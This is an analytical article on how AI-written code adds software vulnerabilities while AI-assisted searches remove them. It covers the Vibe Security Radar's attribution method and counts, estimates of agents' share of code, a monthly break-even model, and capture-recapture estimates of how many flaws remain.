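The system first collects security advisories from public databases, including GitHub's, and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw. For the toy parser, that commit might change the line `if (n > size - 2) return 0;` so that it also rejects names longer than eight bytes.

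The radar then runs `git blame` on the code as it was before the fix. This command shows which commit last changed each line of a file, and the radar treats the commit that last changed the faulty line as the suspect. If the project squashed several commits into one, the radar tries to recover the originals from GitHub, because one of them may still have a co-author line.

Next, it checks the suspect commit for signs of 40 AI coding tools, such as a co-author line, a bot's email address or a phrase that a tool adds to its messages. It ignores bots that only do routine work, such as updating a project's dependencies.

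A language model then studies the fix to work out what caused the flaw and whether the suspect commit introduced it. This step matters because the last commit to change a line may not have introduced the flaw. If a person had made the mistake in the toy parser in January and an agent had reformatted the code in March, `git blame` would point to the agent. *TraceVIC* (2026) describes this as a weakness of the most widely used tracing method, which picks the most recent change, while a later variant picks the earliest. Both methods start from lines that the fix deleted, so they have little to trace if a developer fixed the flaw only by adding a line.

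The radar's code checks cases in two rounds. The first removes commits that clearly had nothing to do with the flaw, and about 80% of the cases it keeps are correct, according to the project's GitHub description. In the second, an agent investigates the project's history and decides whether AI-written code "helped cause" the vulnerability, which is a looser standard than showing that AI alone caused it.

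### The radar's count and its blind spots

The radar found 6 vulnerabilities from AI-written code that were published in January 2026, 15 from February and at least 35 from March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The newest public total is 78, including 43 of high or critical severity. It covers 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, so March is incomplete. The data on the public dashboard still ended on that date when Panorama's *Vibe Coding* described it in the summer.

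The count rose from 6 to 35 in two months, but programmers were also using agents more and people were searching for flaws more intensively, so the rise does not show that AI code became six times as dangerous. A few heavily examined projects can also dominate the count. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, accounts for about 20 of the cases. The list also includes flaws in older infrastructure, such as one in wolfSSL that an attacker could exploit only with physical access to the device.

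The total of 78 cases is too low, partly because Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* can trace an advisory only if it finds a fix. It scanned 46,831 advisories and found fixes for only 24% of them, or about 11,200. The 78 cases are 0.7% of those, and if the rest had the same share, the total would be about 325.

Even when the radar finds the right commit, it can identify AI authorship only if the tool left a signature. OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely vibe-coded, but someone has removed most traces of AI from its history. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the radar, uses projects like this to estimate that the real number is 5 to 10 times the radar's count, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. With 78 published cases, that would be about 390 to 780 vulnerabilities over the whole period, including roughly 175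 to 350 in March.

A rough calculation supports this range. If 41% of AI-written flaws left no signature, the same share as for projects that had agent configuration files but no traces in their commits, the figure of 325 would rise to about 550, seven times the published count. This relies on two uncertain assumptions, that the advisories without a known fix resemble the others and that flaws lack signatures as often as projects do.

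Hanqing Zhao also warns against treating the count as a ratio. In nearly all the other advisories, the radar found no sign of AI, but that doesn't mean people wrote the faulty code. Comparing AI with human programmers would also require knowing how much code each had written.

Estimates based on published flaws leave out those that nobody has found yet. Mozilla and Google discovered bugs in their browsers that were 13 to 20 years old. Most agent-written code is less than two years old, so the radar counts only the flaws that people found quickly. People will still be publishing CVEs in the 2030s for flaws in some of the code from 2026.

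### How much code AI writes

Estimates of AI's share of new code depend on what researchers count. The most useful figures for open-source software come from pull requests. In August 2026, 19.4% of public pull requests in 32 programming languages carried a mark from a coding agent, according to Amplifying, a research group that tracks them. In a sample of 1,990 recent pull requests around the start of December, the share was 17.8%. With a sample that small, the difference may be due to chance.

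The share was 30.6% for Swift, which developers mainly use for Apple devices, but only 11.3% for C, 11.2% for C++ and 9% for Java. C and C++ are the main languages of the Linux kernel, browsers and the libraries in OSS-Fuzz, so agents apparently write less of the code where the memory flaws described in earlier sections occur.

These shares are minimums. If 41% of agent-written changes carried no sign of the agent, the true share of pull requests would be about 33%, and about 19% for C and C++. A reasonable estimate is therefore that agents wrote a fifth to a third of open-source pull requests in late 2026. Their share of merged lines may differ, because maintainers reject some changes and, as *Agentic Much?* (2026) found, agent-assisted commits tend to be larger than purely human ones.

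Other measures give similar results, although they count different things:

- **Projects:** agents had worked on between 22.2% and 28.7% of 128,018 GitHub projects by 21 February 2026, according to the published version of *Agentic Much?*. An earlier version of the study had put the range at 15.9% to 22.6%.
- **Production code:** AI wrote 26.9% of the code from 4.2 million developers between November 2025 and February 2026, up from 22% in the previous quarter, according to Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* (2026). Surveys give about 42%, partly because they include code that people wrote with some help from AI.
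- **Companies that use AI tools:** Veracode says that AI writes about half of their committed code. This figure leaves out companies that don't use the tools.

AI code is also unevenly spread across projects, so an average share is a poor guide to any particular one. *Between the Commits* examined 205 repositories from a collection of conversations between programmers and agents. Even in this group, 57% had no commits that the study could attribute to AI, while AI had written 55.6% of the commits in one repository.

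The total amount of code has also grown. GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, reported 275 million commits a week in 2026, compared with 1 billion in all of 2025, according to Claw Times (2026). That is about 14 times the 2025 weekly average. Agents opened more than 17 million pull requests in March, up from about 4 million the previous September.

It is hard to tell how much of this growth is in open-source software. By 1 December, Amplifying (2026) had attributed 225.8 million public commits and pull requests to agents, which is less than one week of commits at the rate Daigle gave. Most of the new commits must therefore be in private projects, lack an agent's signature or come from other kinds of automation. Commits are also a poor measure of how much code is written, since some tools make one after every prompt.

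### Worse code and more code

The gross number of flaws from AI is the total number of flaws in AI-written code. The extra number is how many more flaws exist than if people had worked without AI. The two numbers differ because people would have written some of the same code themselves and made mistakes in it.

Let *A* be the amount of AI-written code, *R* the amount of human code it replaced, and *a* and *h* the number of flaws per line in AI and human code. The gross number is *Aa*. The extra number is *Aa* − *Rh*, which can be divided into two parts:

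**extra flaws = *R*(*a* − *h*) + (*A* − *R*)*a***

The number of flaws AI-written code adds has two parts. The first is the difference in flaws when AI writes code that people would have written anyway, which is negative if AI makes fewer mistakes than they would. The second is the flaws in the additional code that AI leads to, since even good code can contain flaws.

Suppose that AI writes a million lines of code in place of 400,000 lines that people would have written, and that the human code would have had 0.5 flaws per 1,000 lines. The table shows the result for three levels of AI quality. The numbers are invented, although the flaw density in the first row is close to what Schreiber and Tippe found in Copilot's Python code.

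| AI flaws per 1,000 lines | Gross flaws | Extra flaws | From worse code | From more code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 600 | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 200 | −40 | 240 |

In the last row, AI code has 20% fewer flaws per line than human code, but there are still 200 more flaws overall. Better models alone may therefore not stop the number of flaws from growing.

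The evidence on whether AI makes code worse is mixed. The AI Downside reports that in a Stanford experiment, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more confident that it was safe. Panorama describes a newer study in which 44 professionals completed security tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot improved some aspects of how the code worked but did not significantly change how securely the participants used programming interfaces. A study this small could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Neither experiment tested the agents of late 2026.

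The evidence that AI leads to more code is better. Commits on GitHub rose 14-fold in a year, which people could not have achieved without AI. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) argues that much of the new code is for applications and libraries that nobody would otherwise have written, and that people may still be writing about as much as before. If so, *R* is small compared with *A*, and nearly all the flaws in AI-written code are extra.

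This probably applies less to established open-source projects. Their maintainers have limited time to review changes, so an AI-written change is more likely to replace a human-written one. The effect of more code should be greatest in new projects, many of which have hardly any users. A flaw in an application that one person runs at home adds as much to the total as a flaw in OpenSSL but endangers far fewer people.

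## Comparing the two rates

The number of unfixed flaws in a body of code grows when new code adds flaws faster than patches remove them. The figures in earlier sections allow a rough estimate of how AI affects both rates, although some of the inputs are guesses.

### A monthly account

For a given set of projects, the number of flaws that AI-written code adds each month is:

**flaws added = *L* × *d* × *e***

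*L* is the amount of AI-written code merged, in thousands of lines, *d* is the number of flaws per thousand lines, and *e* is the share of those flaws that escape the checks before release. The number removed, *P*, is the number of distinct flaws that a model helped to find and that developers patched. The two flows are equal when:

***L* = *P* ÷ (*d* × *e*)**

If agents write more code than this, AI adds more flaws than it helps to remove. The table applies the formula to 1,000 established open-source projects, roughly the number Anthropic has scanned.

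| Monthly input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written lines merged (thousands) | 200 | 1,000 | 6,000 | Assumed |
| Flaws per thousand lines | 0.007 | 0.06 | 0.6 | Low and high measured on other code, middle assumed |
| Share that escapes checks | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | Assumed |
| **Flaws added** | **0.35** | **30** | **3,600** | Calculated |
| **Flaws removed** | **100** | **500** | **1,500** | Estimated from published counts |

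Nobody appears to have published the number of AI-written lines merged. The three values are based on the assumptions that an average project merges 2,000, 5,000 or 20,000 lines a month and that agents write 10%, 20% or 30% of them.

The two measured densities differ by a factor of almost 90. The lower one comes from *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006), which counted the vulnerabilities reported in the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. It is probably too low, because it leaves out vulnerabilities that nobody had found. The higher one, the rate for Copilot's Python files given in the previous section, may include many false alarms. The middle value is about nine times the lower one and a tenth of the higher one. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel gives a rough check. It found 948 flaws in 2.8 million lines, or 0.34 per thousand lines, but OpenAI chose those lines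 because they matter for security. If the rest of the kernel had no such flaws, the rate for the whole kernel would be about 0.02.

The low figure for removals is the pace of patches for Anthropic's reports, about three a day. The middle figure adds Patch the Planet's merged patches and an average month of Chrome fixes, then rounds up to account for smaller programmes. The high figure combines the Anthropic and Patch the Planet patches with the months in which Chrome and Firefox each fixed the most, which were different months. Some of these patches fixed ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

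With the middle values, AI adds 30 flaws a month and helps to remove 500. If people write the other 4 million lines a month with the same density of flaws, and the same share of them escapes, they add another 120, and the total number of flaws still falls by 350 a month. In the worst combination, AI adds 3,600 flaws a month and helps to remove 100.

### Which input decides the answer

Changing only one input in the table does not reverse the middle result. Raising the density to 0.6 increases the flaws added to 300 a month, and raising the volume of code to 6 million lines increases them to 180, both below the 500 removed. Raising both inputs together reverses the result, with 1,800 flaws added a month. The share of flaws that escapes checks matters less because it can at most double.

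The result reverses if the comparison covers all public code instead of 1,000 established projects. At the middle values, agents that merge about 17 million lines a month add as many flaws as the searches remove. Amplifying counted 225.8 million public commits and pull requests by agents up to 1 December. If agents made these evenly over two years, that would be about 9.4 million a month, and an average of two merged lines in each would total more than 17 million. The number of flaws removed would hardly change, since most published searches concentrate on established projects.

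Whether AI removes more flaws than it adds therefore depends on the volume of code, which depends mainly on which projects are counted. AI is probably reducing the number of flaws in the projects that companies search most, but adding flaws to public code as a whole.

These are gross figures, so they include flaws that people would have introduced had they written the same code. The next table uses the middle values, with 1 million AI-written lines a month, and varies how much human code those lines replaced.

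| Flaws per line in AI code | Gross flaws a month | Extra, if AI replaced 400,000 human lines | Extra, if AI replaced 1 million human lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower than in human code | 24 | 12 | −6 |
| Same as in human code | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| Twice as high | 60 | 48 | 30 |

In established projects, AI code is more likely to replace human code, so the number of extra flaws may be close to zero or even negative. For public code as a whole, counting only the extra flaws instead of all flaws in AI code makes little difference. If AI code is as good as human code and 40% of it replaced human code, the break-even point rises from 17 million to 28 million lines a month, or about three lines per commit.

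Removals need the same correction, because people would eventually have found some of the flaws that AI found. The correction is probably small over a year or two, given how long flaws used to survive.

### Why the two counts are hard to compare

Subtracting the number of flaws added from the number removed gives a flaw in OpenSSL the same weight as one in an application with ten users. Weighting flaws by the number of users wouldn't fully fix this, since an application with ten users may hold a hospital's records.

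A flaw in a popular library also exists in many places. One in the image editor ImageMagick can reach 18 or more packages that other people build from it, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). Fixing it in ImageMagick counts as one removal in a tally of upstream patches, although some of those packages may remain vulnerable for months.

New applications create a different problem because each one must be tracked and updated. Help Net Security's article on the 2026 forecast reports that FIRST, an association of security teams, advises companies to plan around the number of different products they run, because this affects their workload more than the number of bugs does. A company with 200 small AI-written tools has to maintain all 200, and probably nobody outside the company is searching them for flaws.

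Severity also differs. *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026), from the newsletter AI Central, reports that Google's analysts found that half of the flaws AI discovered could let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of all CVEs. Part of this difference may come from what the searchers were looking for. No comparable figure seems to exist for the flaws that AI-written code adds.

The two rates also cover flaws from different periods. People wrote most of the flaws that AI is now removing, some of them more than a decade ago. Once developers have cleared this backlog, which took decades to build up, removals will fall towards the rate at which new flaws arrive. People and agents will keep adding flaws for as long as they write code.

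Counts of published flaws will for some time understate how many flaws AI-written code adds. Of the 36 known flaws that first appeared in OpenBSD versions 2.4 to 2.7, only 11 became known within about 18 months of release, according to Ozment and Schechter's data. If flaws in AI-written code became known at the same pace, a count made after 18 months would miss more than two-thirds of those eventually found. AI searches may now shorten the delay, but mainly in the projects they cover.

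### Sparse or dense

Removing a flaw helps most if few others remain. The security writer Bruce Schneier asked in 2014 whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful (researchers also say "dense"). If they are sparse, a patch has a good chance of removing the flaw an attacker would have found next, and a long enough search will find them all. If they are dense, the attacker finds another one, and thousands of patches may make little difference.

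Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* makes the best-known case for doubting that searching for flaws uses up the supply. Rescorla studied vulnerability reports for four operating systems and found no convincing fall in the rate of discovery for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. The rate did fall for Red Hat 6.2, but there were possible explanations other than a shrinking supply. The data were consistent with people finding flaws at a constant rate for years, in which case finding and patching them had not noticeably improved the software.

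Ozment and Schechter thought Rescorla's database was too unreliable about when each flaw was introduced. They chose OpenBSD, whose developers had always made security a priority, and used its full history of changes to work out by hand when 140 vulnerabilities had entered the code. Of these, 87 were already present in version 2.3, released in May 1998. People reported 58 of those older flaws in the first half of the study period and only 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. Half of the reported older flaws took at least 2.6 years to find.

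They then tried to estimate how many flaws were left by fitting seven statistical models to the gaps between reports, which should lengthen as flaws become scarcer. Only one model fitted acceptably. It implied that people had found 67.6% of the older flaws by November 2005, which would leave about 42.

A fall in reports can also mean that fewer people are looking, and vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched or how skilled they were. This kind of model also assumes that future searchers will resemble past ones. In 2026, Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD produced several dozen findings. Some may not be vulnerabilities, and many may be in newer code, so they don't refute the estimate of 42. But they are a lot for one inexpensive search of a system that people had audited for another 20 years. The worst of them was the 27-year-old network flaw. In *The day after the zero-days*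 (2026), Niels Provos recounts that he added the flawed code in November 1998, a few months after the study's starting point.

Later evidence is also mixed. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox data, and concluded that both had become more secure, although newer code was not necessarily better. But a few years later, Mozilla's AI system found 271 flaws for a single Firefox release. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* covered a wider range of projects and found no clear rise or fall in the number of security bugs over time, though individual projects can have strong trends.

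Gaynor, in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, explains why such estimates fail. People tend to assume they will keep finding flaws at the same rate as before, until a new tool finds far more. When coverage-guided fuzzers became good, for example, almost any program that parsed files turned out to be full of flaws. How common flaws seem can therefore depend on the tool used to look for them.

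### How often two people find the same flaw

Another way to judge the density of flaws is to see how often separate searchers find the same one. If there are only a few flaws, this should happen often.

In 2017, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, studied a private collection of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers) and the exploits written for them, from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders had found 0.87% of a given stock after 90 days and 5.7% after a year, according to CyberScoop. After 14 years, the figure was 40%. The average zero-day survived for 6.9 years. About a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter a decade or more, and severe flaws did not disappear faster than minor ones, according to The Intercept (2017).

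Those rates suggest that flaws were dense, at least for the skilled people who built the collection. But RAND could detect a collision only when a flaw became public, so it would have missed any case where two intelligence agencies secretly held the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a presentation of the study, Ablon notes that comparing several private collections would have been better.

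Collisions look much more common now. In the PHP case, the security company Calif found the flaw in August 2026 with an OpenAI model, and researchers at Wiz found it days later with Google's Gemini, according to AI Central. The code was more than ten years old. Linus Torvalds told kernel contributors that if they find a bug with AI tools, "the chances are somebody else found it too", as quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026). The kernel's documentation now includes a request to treat any bug found with a language model as public, according to Lbath and colleagues.

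This could mean that fewer flaws remain, or that people with similar models are looking in the same places and finding the same fraction of a large number of flaws.

### Estimating what is left

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and catch some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch tells them roughly what share of all the fish they caught the first time. The method is called capture-recapture, and it works in the same way for two searches of the same code:

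**estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both**

Suppose team A finds 60 flaws, team B finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. Team A found 40% of team B's flaws, so it presumably found 40% of all flaws, and the total would be 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150. The teams have found 90 distinct flaws between them, which leaves 60 still to be found.

The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge offers a test of the method, because the organisers planted a known total of 63 flaws. Ordinary fuzzers found 34 and the AI systems found 54, and 32 of these were found by both. The formula gives a total of about 57. The two groups had found 56 distinct flaws, so the estimate implied that they had missed about one, when they had actually missed seven.

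The formula assumes that the searches are independent, so that team B is as likely to find a flaw that team A found as one that team A missed. But some flaws are easy for every team to find and others are hard for every team, and most of the AI systems also ran fuzzers. The searches therefore overlap more than independent ones would, which makes the estimated total too low.

Similar models could make this error much worse. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, but today's models can recognise only 100 of them. Two models each find 60 of those 100, and about 36 appear in both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of 60 × 60 ÷ 36 = 100. Since the two models found 84 different flaws between them, the estimate implies that 16 remain, when the true number is 916. Adding a third model that misses the same flaws would make the estimate look more reliable without correcting it.

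*MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in real mobile apps, provides some evidence that different agents tend to miss the same flaws. In the benchmark, 76 agent configurations reached a flaw that the researchers could identify, but together they reached only 19 of the 24 listed flaws. If all 24 had been equally easy to reach, 76 random hits would have missed about one, but the agents missed five. The comparison is rough because the flaws were in different apps.

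Models also make similar mistakes when they write code. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three model-written versions of a program gave only 43% of the benefit that three independent versions would have given. But when Unit 42 ran several models on the same projects, the other models missed most of the flaws that the best model found. The amount of overlap probably varies a good deal with the models and instructions.

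The error can also go the other way. If two agents search different files, as Anthropic's do, they will find no flaws in common, and the formula will divide by zero. Estimates from real searches would need to compare only the code that both agents had covered. They would be more useful if the searchers first planted flaws, as DARPA did, to measure how many the models miss.

The age of newly reported flaws is a simpler guide. Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, argues that if tools have found nearly everything in a project, they should soon find only recent mistakes. In April, neither the average age of curl's vulnerabilities nor the number of bug fixes had started to fall. That month's release fixed eight vulnerabilities. The October release fixed 22, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). Stenberg cautions that curl is only one project.

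Lbath and colleagues also see no sign that flaws are running out in the code whose age they could determine. They could determine it for most of the kernel's CVE records but only 2–3% of the others. OpenAI's kernel searches are further evidence against exhaustion, since a new model found far more flaws in October than its predecessor had in July. The flaws that older models can find may still be running out, but nobody seems to have published a test that runs the same model on the same code repeatedly, fixing the flaws found in each round before the next.

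### Will defenders gain in the long run?

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually. Attackers and defenders can use similar models, but developers can use them before anyone else sees the code, so they can fix many flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. In the monthly account, this lowers *e*, the share of new flaws that escape. The stock of old flaws shrinks as developers fix them, and few new ones take their place. Carlini and colleagues point to fuzzers, which people once feared would help attackers but are now a standard defence. They also expect the transition to be "fraught", and attackers may have the advantage for a while.

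Torvalds takes a similar view of the kernel. In Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel*, he calls the surge of AI-found bugs "short-term pain" with long-term benefits. Public CVE records give this view some support. In 2026, the number of records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose faster than the number issued by outsiders, reversing the earlier trend. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that code owners have gained the most from AI searches so far.

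The argument depends on *e* becoming small. Testing this would require developers to publish the share of new flaws that their checks miss, which Google has not done for Chrome. The argument also depends on people running the checks, and someone who asks an agent for a small application may never run them.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that finding flaws is no longer the difficult part, because language models make suspected flaws cheap to find while people still have to validate them, review patches and release updates. In the paper's cost model, validation costs grow with the number of candidates, real or not. For example, checking 1,000 candidates for an hour each at $70 an hour costs $70,000. That is $140 per real flaw if half the candidates are real, and $700 if a tenth are. A cheaper search that produces more false candidates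 can therefore make each real flaw more expensive to fix.

A growing backlog of unpatched reports, like Anthropic's, can increase the danger even though it does not mean that software contains more flaws. The flaws existed before anyone reported them, but an attacker's model can probably find a flaw that another model has found. According to Help Net Security, the security company Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report and an installed fix.

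If repair were falling badly behind, fixes should be taking longer, but the best-dated records show little sign of that so far. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and gives vendors 120 days to fix them. The median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It reached 148 days in the latest quarter, but that quarter includes only 28 fixes. The sample also covers only flaws that vendors fixed, so unfixed ones don't affect the median. To test the critics' claim properly, researchers would have to track every report from the day it was sent, including those still open.

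Rushed repairs may also do harm. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies in one week of November, and cites reporting that suggests the rush to install patches caused them. Outages have many causes, so confirming this would require an account of each outage.

Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, thinks that developers won't be able to keep up if they fix flaws one at a time, and that they should remove whole classes of flaws instead. He once helped a team whose web application had a few hundred thousand lines of old code. Nearly every database query allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into the data a program sends to its database. The team wrote one function that handled queries safely, moved every query to it, and added an automatic check that rejected any other method. This fixed thousands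 of flaws in a week or two, without a review of each query, and stopped new ones of the same kind.

A change like this reduces the stock and lowers *d*, because neither a person nor an agent can easily make the same mistake again. The strongest evidence comes from Android, where Google has been writing new code in memory-safe languages. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues cite. Memory-safe languages don't prevent missing permission checks like Temporal's, because the right check depends on what each project's developers mean to allow.
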